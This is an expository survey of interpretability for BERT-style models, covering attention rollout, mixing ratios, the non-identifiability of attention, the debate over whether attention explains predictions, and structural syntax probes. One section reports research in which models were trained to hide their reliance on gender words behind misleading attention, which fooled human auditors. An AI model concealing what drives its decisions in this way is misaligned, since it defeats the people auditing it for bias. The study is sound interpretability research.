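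| Model and comparison | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb number, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SST-2, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow are clearly better than raw weights on the verb task. On sentiment, all three are nearly unrelated to the gradients, although this test used only 100 sentences.

Rollout did worse in a newer comparison. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 and tested how well 13 methods pick out the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed words and wrongly chosen ones, was 0.327 for raw attention from the last layer, 0.258 for random choice and 0.133 for rollout. This measures plausibility, so a low score doesn't prove that rollout misdescribes the network. It does show that tracing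 attention through all the layers can produce a less convincing explanation than using the last layer alone.

### How much a layer really mixes

One weakness of rollout is the factor of ½, which assumes that attention and the residual connection matter equally in every layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the balance instead. They split the vector that leaves the attention step into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, and defined the mixing ratio as

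r = ‖from others‖ / (‖from others‖ + ‖from itself‖)

The estimate for BERT-base falls sharply as the calculation takes in more of the network.

| What the calculation includes | Mean mixing ratio (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2 |
| Weights, with rollout's equal split | 48.6 |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3 |
| All of these and the normalisation step | 18.8 |

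Each layer of BERT makes a fairly small change to a token's vector, although the attention weights give the impression that it rebuilds the vector almost entirely from other tokens. This may help explain why Michel and colleagues could remove so many attention heads without much harm to performance.

A low mixing ratio in each layer can still add up to heavy mixing by the end. As a crude calculation, if every layer kept 81% from the token itself and nothing returned from other positions, about 8% of the original (0.81¹²) would remain after 12 layers.

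Estimates of the exact amount differ, though. The gradient method gave a token's own share as 30.6% after one layer, while the lowest own share that Kobayashi and colleagues found for any token in any layer was 38.7%. This could be because a gradient describes the effect of a small change and doesn't account for the size of the input vector, and because the gradient calculation includes the feed-forward network, which the mixing ratio leaves out.

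*GlobEnc* (2022) combines the two lines of work. It calculates each layer's contributions from vector lengths, residual connections and both normalisation steps, then multiplies them across layers as rollout does. It found that the two normalisation steps counteract each other, so including only one distorts the result.

Rollout also tends to lose the differences between positions as more layers are multiplied, a problem that Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) analysed mathematically in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. Every row of a rollout matrix sums to 1, and multiplying such matrices tends to make their rows more alike. In the two-token example, the weights on "not" in the two rows differ by 0.6 in the first averaged matrix and by 0.7 in the second, but by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 in the rollout. Twelve layers with a factor of 0.7 would leave a difference of about 0.01, so rollout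 would assign nearly the same weights for every position, whatever the network had learned. Biccari and colleagues found that the rows did become more alike with depth in Transformers trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar data. They recommend rollout only as a description of how attention spreads, "not as a causal explanation or faithful attribution of the complete Transformer".

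### Different weights, same output

Suppose three tokens have single numbers as their values, 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. So do the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The middle token can have any weight between 0 and 1, as long as the other two share the rest equally. Nothing later in the network can depend on which of these weightings the head used, because the output is the same.

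Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens in real heads when the text is long enough. For a text of n tokens, stack the vectors f(xⱼ) as the rows of a matrix T. If a is the row of weights for one token, the head's output is aT. Another row of weights, a + b, gives the same output if

bT = 0

The rows b that satisfy this equation form the null space of T. Its dimension is n minus the rank of T, where the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. In BERT-base the rank can't exceed 64, because every value vector has 64 numbers. With more than 64 tokens, some rows of T must be linear combinations of others, so the null space contains nonzero vectors.

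The new weights must also be nonnegative and sum to 1. They sum to 1 if the entries of b sum to 0, which adds one more equation and leaves at least n − 65 dimensions. They stay positive if b is small enough, because softmax makes every original weight positive. A passage of 128 tokens therefore has at least 63 independent directions in which the weights could change without affecting the head's output, so in statistical terms the weights are not identifiable from the output.

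Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that lies in the null space, and called the remainder effective attention. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, all the equivalent weightings have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers still give an output of 2 but sum to 0.86, so they are no longer shares, and in other cases some are negative. With effective attention, the peak of attention to [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappeared on the Wikipedia passages. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposed a different correction, "efficient" attention, which keeps the weights as a probability distribution.

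The proof doesn't account for how a head produces its weights. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues pointed out that the scores before softmax are products of queries and keys with 64 numbers each, so the score matrix has a rank of at most 64. They trained a small sentiment classifier and, for each review of 66 to 128 tokens, used the method in the proof to build 1,000 random alternative sets of weights. The head could not have produced any of these sets, because each would have required a score matrix of higher rank. This test doesn't rule out other alternatives that the head could produce, and they still consider the weights of ordinary Transformers "prone to be non-unique".

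The problem rarely arises for single film-review sentences. The SST-2 validation sentences average 25 tokens, far below 64, and effective attention was identical to the raw weights for texts that short. The norm-based measure still differs from the weights in short texts, so correcting for vector length is more relevant to SST-2. These corrections don't address adversarial attention, in which researchers look for different weights that leave a model's prediction almost unchanged.

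### The feed-forward network and the classifier

Even a perfect account of attention would leave out the feed-forward networks, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in BERT's layers. These networks can't move information between tokens, but they can strengthen one word's contribution to a token's vector and weaken another's.

An attended word's contribution to the result is hard to measure because the network contains a non-linear function, so the effects of the words can't just be added together. A simple example is a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If "not" contributes 3 and "film" contributes −4, the sum is −1 and the result is 0. Applied to each contribution separately, the function gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. There is no single correct way to divide the actual result between the two words.

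In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) divided the feed-forward network's output among the input tokens using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients as the input grows from zero to its actual value. They compared maps of token contributions before and after each step, measuring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps. In BERT-base, the feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 on average, with the largest changes in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. It often strengthened links between the pieces of a word or the words of a fixed expression. The residual connection and normalisation that follow partly reversed these changes, so a method that skips the whole block loses less than one that includes only half of it.

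The length of a word's contribution to the final [CLS] vector also doesn't determine how much the word affects the classifier's decision. With two labels, the decision depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the [CLS] vector has two numbers and this difference equals the second one. A word that contributes (0, 0.5) then affects the decision, while a word that contributes the much longer vector (3, 0) does not.

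Rollout does not account for this step. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, for image classifiers, that rollout estimates what reaches [CLS] regardless of which label scores highest. For "The film was not good", rollout would give each word the same value whether the label being explained was "positive" or "negative".

### Recent advice on attribution

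Recent methods often link attention to the label by combining it with gradients. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and average over all heads and layers. If [SEP] has a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.01, it gets 0.008, while "not" with a weight of 0.15 and a gradient of 2 gets 0.3. Unlike rollout values, these values depend on the label. But setting negative gradients to zero hides evidence against the label, so an explanation of the label "negative" might omit "good" even if "good" lowered that label's score.

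Eggen and colleagues then divide the credit among the words with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each player adds to every possible group of other players. Shapley values have attractive mathematical properties, and attention flows have been shown to be Shapley values too. But those properties apply to the game the researcher defines, so if that game consists of attention weights and gradients, the values are faithful to the classifier only to the extent that the game resembles it.

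Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that every attribution method makes assumptions. They advise researchers to report what the method treats as a missing word, what it compares the input with, how it alters the input, and what quantity it distributes among the words. These choices matter for negation. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", which is clearly positive. Replacing "not" with BERT's mask token leaves a gap that could hold "not" or "very", so the two approaches can give "not" quite different importance in the same model.

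Mihaila instead recommends judging explanations by their agreement with people, because removing words creates unnatural text and makes tests of faithfulness unreliable. He trained a small network to predict human-marked words from the last layer's attention to and from [CLS]. It scored 0.398 on SST-2, ahead of all 13 existing methods, although its training data came from two other tasks. The network can show readers the words they would expect to see, but not whether the classifier relied on them. Because it was trained to match human choices, it could highlight "not" even when BERT had ignored that word.

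## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Suppose a classifier labels "The film was not good" as negative, and a plot of its attention weights highlights "not". Most readers would find the plot a plausible explanation, but it would not be a faithful one if the classifier had relied on "was" instead, perhaps because that word is common in bad reviews.

In 2019, several groups of researchers tested whether attention weights are faithful and reached different answers, partly because they used "explanation" in different ways. Most of them studied models simpler than BERT, in which a recurrent network called a BiLSTM processes the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each position. A single attention layer then gives each position one weight, and a classifier uses the weighted sum of the vectors. For "The film was not good", such a model produces five weights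 and BERT-base produces 7,056, so the simpler model's weights are easier to read as a ranking of the words.

### Two conditions for an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that such weights don't explain predictions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. Very different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, they are an equally good explanation of the original one.
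3. In standard models, neither condition reliably holds.
4. The weights in those models are therefore not meaningful explanations.

To check for agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and the other on how much the output changed when they left the word out. The table gives the average correlation (Kendall's τ).

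| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leaving words out | Averaging encoder, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, negative sentences | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb, negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| CNN, questions about news stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.40 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and 0.69 means about 85%.

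The averaging encoder has no recurrent network, so each position's vector depends only on the word at that position. Agreement is much better with this encoder, which suggests that the choice of encoder causes part of the problem. After a BiLSTM, the vector at "good" also contains information from "not", so a weight on that position isn't a weight on one word. This doesn't justify the usual practice of colouring words by their weights, because readers assume each colour describes a single word.

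Jain and Wallace argue that attention agrees poorly with more than one reasonable measure of importance. They don't treat gradients, one of those measures, as the true one.

### Different weights, same verdict

To find out whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model fixed and replaced only its attention weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another, they searched for weights α̃ that were as far as possible from the original weights α but hardly changed the output ŷ:

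maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that don't overlap.

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review that ends by calling the film a waste of time. The model gave "waste" a high weight and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. When they moved the attention to "was", the probability was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, they found alternative weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged, even in some cases where the original weights were concentrated on a single word. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, where changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few terms strongly indicate the diagnosis.

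A little algebra shows how the weights can matter so little. If hₜ is the vector at position t and θ is the classifier's parameters, then

θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ = Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

The text's score is the weighted average of the scores its positions would get on their own. The table gives invented scores for "what a waste".

| Position | Original weight | Shuffled weight | Score after a BiLSTM | Score without context |
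|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.1 | 0.8 | −4.4 | 0 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 | −4.6 | 0 |
| waste | 0.8 | 0.1 | −5.0 | −6.0 |

After the BiLSTM, every position contains information from "waste", so shuffling the attention weights only moves the average from −4.9 to −4.5, and the probability of a positive review stays at about 0.01. Without context, shuffling moves the average from −4.8 to −0.6 and the probability from 0.01 to 0.35. The high attention weight on "waste" therefore isn't responsible for the BiLSTM's prediction, though the word itself may well be.

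The limit of 0.01 is also easy to satisfy when the model is already confident. If the probability starts at 0.01, any result between 0 and 0.02 counts as unchanged, so the score could fall from −4.6 to −100 without breaking the limit.

### Removing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer by importance, a less demanding standard than ranking the words of the text. They set some weights to zero, scaled up the rest so they again summed to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, with attention over either words or whole sentences.

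Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, but often neither made much difference. In a model that attends to sentences and assigns topics to questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted topic in 8.7% of cases where removing a random sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3% of cases. In 89.6%, neither removal changed the predicted topic. Serrano and Smith suggest that the topic is often clear from several sentences, so losing one has little effect.

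They then removed items one at a time until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should require few removals. Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than removing them at random, but ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually took even fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In many cases, they had to remove most of the items before the decision changed, so an explanation listing those items would be very long.

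Attention did much better in models without an encoder, where it was about as good as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging encoder.

Gradients may do better partly because they have a sign. An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. A model might give "good" and "not" equally high weights in our example sentence, although only "not" is evidence for a negative label. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

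### Weights that a model could have learned

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. One part of the network computes the attention weights, and training adjusts that part together with the encoder and the classifier. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and inserted weights that the model might never produce.

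Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could vary 179 weights while holding one output number nearly constant, and it would be surprising if it failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that showing the original weights are arbitrary would require a single retrained model that makes the same predictions with different weights across the whole dataset.

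They also argued that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, but not necessarily the only one, so finding a second explanation doesn't make the first false.

They proposed four tests. The table gives F1 scores on the positive class for three of them. The "simple network" processes each word without context and, unless stated otherwise, uses attention weights that come from elsewhere.

| Model | SST | IMDb |
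|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned attention | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM, trained to have different attention | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, learns its own weights | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM with different attention | 0.592 | 0.700 |

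If a model does just as well when every position has the same weight, it doesn't need attention, and changing its weights can't reveal much. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped two news datasets for this reason. They kept SST but called it borderline, because equal weights lowered the score by only 0.009.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting parameters. On SST, the attention weights were surprisingly similar across the eight, so they aren't arbitrary, even though the model hardly needs them. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights are less striking for these patients, since ordinary retraining also produces large differences.

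A simpler network did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are useful, and a different model can use that information.

**A trained adversary.** Finally, they trained the kind of model that they thought Jain and Wallace's argument required. Its loss for each text was

loss = |ŷₐ − ŷ| − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α)

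where ŷₐ and αₐ are the new model's prediction and weights, ŷ and α are the original model's, and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. (The formula is for two classes.) A larger λ rewards more unusual attention.

The training succeeded. On IMDb, one such model's attention weights diverged from the original weights by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69, while its predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. On SST, the weights could change almost without limit with little effect on the predictions. But on the other datasets, very different weights changed the predictions more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had implied.

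Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed part of the claim they were criticising. Their counterargument rests on the last row of the table, which shows that the adversary's weights are nearly useless to the simple network, so they aren't an equally good guide to the words.

That row is open to another interpretation. The adversary's BiLSTM can move information about "waste" to the position of "was", where the adversary can attend to it. The simple network has no BiLSTM, so the vector at "was" contains nothing useful to it. The adversary's weights could then be faithful to its own vectors but mislead a reader about which words mattered.

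Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found some support for treating attention weights as explanations. They grouped the most attended vectors from all the test texts, then the second most attended, and so on. They then estimated how much information each group contains about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and the type of attention used in the earlier studies, the more attended groups tended to contain more information, even in models trained as adversaries. However, these results are averages over many texts, and the ranking was unreliable where the weights were close together. Attention weights matched the information estimates less closely with scaled dot-product attention, which BERT uses, although the version they tested was simpler than BERT's.

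An adversary shows that two models can be equally accurate with different attention weights. But because it is a different model from the original, it can't show that the original's weights misdescribe the original.

### Training a model to produce misleading weights

Attention plots could also mislead people deliberately. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to give almost no attention to words that they need. They made a list of "impermissible" words and added a penalty to the usual loss:

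penalty = −λ log(1 − s)

where s is the share of attention that goes to the listed words. The penalty is zero if they get no attention and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

For sentiment, Pruthi and colleagues added a random Wikipedia sentence to each SST review and listed every word of the review as impermissible. The added sentence is unrelated to the film, so a model needs information from the review to do better than guessing. In BERT, they also blocked all attention between the review and the Wikipedia sentence, so that information from the review could not reach the [CLS] token through the Wikipedia sentence. They applied the penalty to attention from [CLS] to the review, either averaged over heads or in whichever head attended most to the review.

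| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Attention to review before (%) | Attention to review after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |
| BiLSTM | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 | 0.07 |
| BERT, average over heads | 90.8 | 90.6 | 59.0 | under 0.001 |
| BERT, highest head | 90.8 | 90.2 | 96.2 | under 0.001 |

The simpler models lost much of their accuracy, but BERT lost almost none. BERT scored 50.4% without the review, so it must still have used the review while giving it practically no attention.

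Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which models can still use words with small attention weights. A BiLSTM can pass information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. On a task where pronouns determine the answer, their BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time after they set the pronouns' weights to zero. A model without an encoder can't do this. Instead, its vectors for the impermissible words grew longer, which made up for their small weights. The researchers had stopped BERT from passing this information through neighbouring words, so it probably relied on something like the second method.

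They also tested whether people would notice. Three graduate students looked at biographies that a BiLSTM had classified as a surgeon's or another physician's, with words highlighted according to their attention weights. The model's accuracy depended partly on words that reveal gender. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the misleading attention, they judged that it had influenced none, and they still rated the highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter's type of adversary also concealed the role of gender, but its highlights were rated only 1.00 because it often put all its attention on one uninformative word.

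Three people are a small sample, but the effect was large and they agreed almost perfectly. An auditor checking a model for bias therefore can't rely on its attention weights without knowing how its developers trained it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary classifiers have misleading weights, since nobody trains them with this penalty, but the ordinary loss doesn't reward faithful weights either.

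### Whether sentiment is a fair test

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought the critics had chosen the wrong tasks. When a model with one attention layer classifies a single text, the score that determines a position's weight depends only on the vector at that position. The layer then works like a gate that scales each vector. When the input is a question and a passage, the weight on each passage word also depends on the question, which is closer to what people usually mean by attention.

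Vashishth and colleagues trained and tested models with equal attention weights. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 points on SST and 0.8 on IMDb, but by 41.8 points on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and by 44 to 48 points on the bAbI questions.

Vashishth and colleagues asked people whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction. For IMDb reviews, they said yes in 84% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the relevant words mostly lost their high weights, but accuracy fell only from 91% to 84%. For bAbI, which pairs a story with a question, accuracy fell from 98% to 24%. The researchers concluded that attention reflects the model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one.

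The large drops are weaker evidence than they seem. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels. The classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects the result only through the weights, so making the weights equal removes its influence entirely. The model needs its attention weights, but the most attended words aren't necessarily responsible for the answer. In Jain and Wallace's results, attention agreed with gradients even less on question answering than on sentiment.

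A gate can still change a prediction by excluding a word, so describing attention as a gate doesn't settle whether its weights explain the prediction. A better reason to distrust the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as a test is that models perform nearly as well on it with equal attention weights as with learned ones.

### What carries over to BERT

The gating argument doesn't apply to BERT, even for a single sentence, because the weight that "good" gives to "not" depends on the vectors of both tokens. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in more and more of BERT's layers and found that accuracy fell substantially on both single texts and pairs of texts. So the early finding that changing the weights hardly matters doesn't hold for BERT when the change is large enough. But shuffling the attention in many layers disrupts most of what the network computes, so the drop in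 accuracy doesn't show which words mattered for a particular prediction.

BERT has many sets of attention weights, so researchers have to choose which to test. They might use the attention of [CLS] in the last layer, average over all heads, or trace the weights through the layers with attention rollout. These methods rank the words differently, so a result for one may not hold for the others. Some objections to using attention as an explanation are stronger for BERT than for the earlier models, because every layer mixes information between words and, in long texts, different weights can produce the same output.

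Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, repeated the agreement test on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. They compared attention with several newer methods for measuring word importance. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the text. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a neutral input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate the same Shapley values. The table gives the average Kendall's τ on SST-2, using raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and rollout for DistilBERT.

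| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.109 | 0.051 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.497 | 0.286 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.473 | 0.062 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.868 | 0.050 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.806 | 0.042 |

In the BiLSTM, the other methods largely agree with each other but not with attention. In DistilBERT, hardly any of the methods agree, and even the two approximations of Shapley values barely agree with each other. Nearly every method, including attention, therefore fails the test in DistilBERT, and it makes little sense to require agreement with methods that contradict one another.

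Kendall's τ may also be too strict, because it gives as much importance to the order of "the" and "was" as to the order of "not" and "good". In one SST-2 sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet their average correlation was only 0.01. Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging attention by rank correlation and instead check whether explanations match human intuition for the task. This would test the explanations' plausibility but not their faithfulness.

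### Recent interventions

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change a Transformer's attention and see whether the output changes as expected. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the move from observing attention to intervening on it. They consider attention plots useful for forming hypotheses, but think a pattern should be tested by intervention before anyone treats it as a cause.

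Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made several decoders attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation by adding a constant to these tokens' attention scores before softmax, in every head and layer. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or a small LLaMA model. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and a larger LLaMA model may have become worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information in their vectors, not through how much attention they receive.

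The evidence for that conclusion is limited. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a small absolute change. The increase was confirmed only for tokens five positions away, while the predictions tested depended on tokens 40 to 90 positions away. In a more targeted experiment, Timkey and Linzen changed GPT-2's predictions by redirecting the attention of its subject heads, although the model still favoured the right noun. Attention weights can evidently affect a prediction without determining it. Both experiments used decoders, and neither tested whether attention weights explain a classifier's choice of label.

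Redundancy makes interventions on attention hard to interpret, as it does with head removal. Kadem and Zheng point out that when components are redundant, the importance of one depends on which others are still working.

### What users make of the highlights

Even a faithful explanation helps little if people can't use it. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested attention highlights with five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from XLNet, a pre-trained Transformer that had learned the same task. The highlights came from the attention in XLNet's last layer, averaged over heads.

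The model was accurate, with an average F1 of 0.97, but the experts didn't find the highlighted words very helpful. Average ratings peaked at about 3 on a five-point scale, and many were close to 2. The experts rated the model's predicted probability above 4.

The ratings also depended on how the researchers displayed the weights. For systematic reviews, coloured backgrounds scored 2.58 and bars under the words scored 1.75, even though people can compare bar lengths more precisely than shades of colour. The experts reported the least frustration when they saw no highlights, perhaps because they already knew the plain interface.

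The study had only five participants and averaged the weights in only one way, so it doesn't show whether attention from other heads would have been more helpful. It also measured perceived usefulness, so the low ratings aren't evidence that the weights were unfaithful. By contrast, Pruthi and colleagues' participants found highlights fairly trustworthy even though they concealed what the model relied on.

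### Disagreements about meaning and about fact

Some of this dispute is about what counts as an explanation, which no experiment can settle. If several words are each enough to produce a negative verdict, as in "dull, lifeless and badly acted", an attention plot that highlights only "dull" shows a real reason but leaves out others. Wiegreffe and Pinter would accept this plot as one explanation among several. Jain and Wallace want an explanation to identify what is responsible for the output, and would object that an equally good plot could highlight "lifeless".

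Whether an explanation needs to be plausible or faithful depends on its purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if it only has to be plausible, the existence of alternative attention weights doesn't count against it, and it should be tested by asking people. But for someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses gender, a plausible explanation that isn't faithful is worse than no explanation.

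Explaining a model also differs from explaining one of its decisions. In their survey *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues call these global and local explanations. Clark and colleagues found that certain heads link objects to verbs, which describes BERT's behaviour over many sentences. This finding is compatible with Jain and Wallace's results, which concern individual predictions.

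Experiments have settled some of the factual disagreements. A single model can be retrained to have very different attention and still make almost the same predictions, at least on several classification tasks. Attention weights rank the inputs to their own layer by importance better than chance, but often worse than gradients do. The weights from ordinary training are not arbitrary, since they help a simpler network with no access to context make predictions.

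It is less clear how faithfully a fine-tuned BERT's attention weights explain its prediction for a single sentence. Pruthi and colleagues showed that the weights can be almost completely misleading, but only in models trained to make them so. Neely and colleagues' comparison can't be used to settle this because it has no reliable standard of faithfulness.

The answer may also depend on how the model was trained. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Tutek and Šnajder (2020), who made attention in recurrent models more faithful by training the vector at each position to stay closer to the word at that position. This fits the early results for models without an encoder, in which a weight on a position was a weight on one word. Concentrating attention on fewer words doesn't seem to help. Meister and colleagues (2021), also cited by Bibal and colleagues, found that it generally lowered the agreement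 between attention and other measures of importance, although it makes the plots easier to read.

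## How syntax trees are read from BERT's word vectors

A probe can recover most of a sentence's dependency tree from BERT's word vectors, although no single attention head contains the whole tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, showed this with the structural probe, which learns a measure of distance between vectors that matches distance in the tree. With BERT-base, it recovers about 80% of the links in newspaper sentences. Later studies found that the probe does much worse when the two linked words are far apart, and that it recovers some grammatical relations far better than others.

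### From distances to a tree

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The film was not good", "the" and "film" are linked, so their distance is 1. The path from "the" to "not" runs through "film" and "good", so their distance is 3. The distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, except for the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

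BERT's vectors contain a lot of information besides syntax, so the raw distance between two vectors is a poor guide to the tree. Hewitt and Manning therefore multiply every vector by a matrix B and measure the squared distance between the results:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ is the vector of word i at one layer of BERT, averaged over its tokens if BERT splits the word. The matrix is the same for all words and sentences, and it is all that the probe learns. BERT stays frozen while training adjusts B to bring the squared distances close to the tree distances d_T:

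min_B Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

The outer sum runs over the training sentences s. Dividing by the square of a sentence's length, |s|², keeps long sentences from dominating the sum, since they have many more pairs of words.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones and left the reason open. Part of it may be geometric. "Film", "was" and "not" are each at distance 1 from "good" and at distance 2 from one another. With ordinary distances, "good" would have to lie exactly halfway between each two of them, which is impossible for three different points. Squared distances avoid this problem if each link has its own perpendicular direction, because by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths along a path then add up. Four numbers per word are enough for our sentence:

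good = (0, 0, 0, 0), film = (1, 0, 0, 0), the = (1, 1, 0, 0), was = (0, 0, 1, 0), not = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Real vectors don't fit the tree this closely. Suppose the probe puts "the" and "film" a little too far in the direction of "was", at (1, 1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0.6, 0). The distances are then as follows.

| Pair | Tree distance | Predicted squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| the – film | 1 | 1.00 |
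| the – was | 3 | 2.16 |
| the – not | 3 | 3.36 |
| the – good | 2 | 2.36 |
| film – was | 2 | 1.16 |
| film – not | 2 | 2.36 |
| film – good | 1 | 1.36 |
| was – not | 2 | 2.00 |
| was – good | 1 | 1.00 |
| not – good | 1 | 1.00 |

The errors add up to 3.12. The formula counts each pair in both orders and divides by 25, so this sentence adds about 0.25 to the loss.

To get a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to link the closest pairs first and skip any pair that would close a loop. The three pairs at 1.00 come first, followed by "film" and "was" at 1.16. All five words are now connected, so the correct link between "film" and "good" is left out. The distance between those two words is only 0.36 too large, but "was" is slightly closer to "film" than "good" is. The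 predicted tree has three of the four links right, a UUAS of 75%.

A spanning tree doesn't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To find this, Hewitt and Manning train another matrix so that the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² approximates a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In our sentence, "good" has depth 0, "film", "was" and "not" have depth 1, and "the" has depth 2. In any linked pair, the deeper word is the dependent.

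### Scores and baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on *Wall Street Journal* sentences with Stanford dependency trees. They compared BERT with ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks, and with several baselines.

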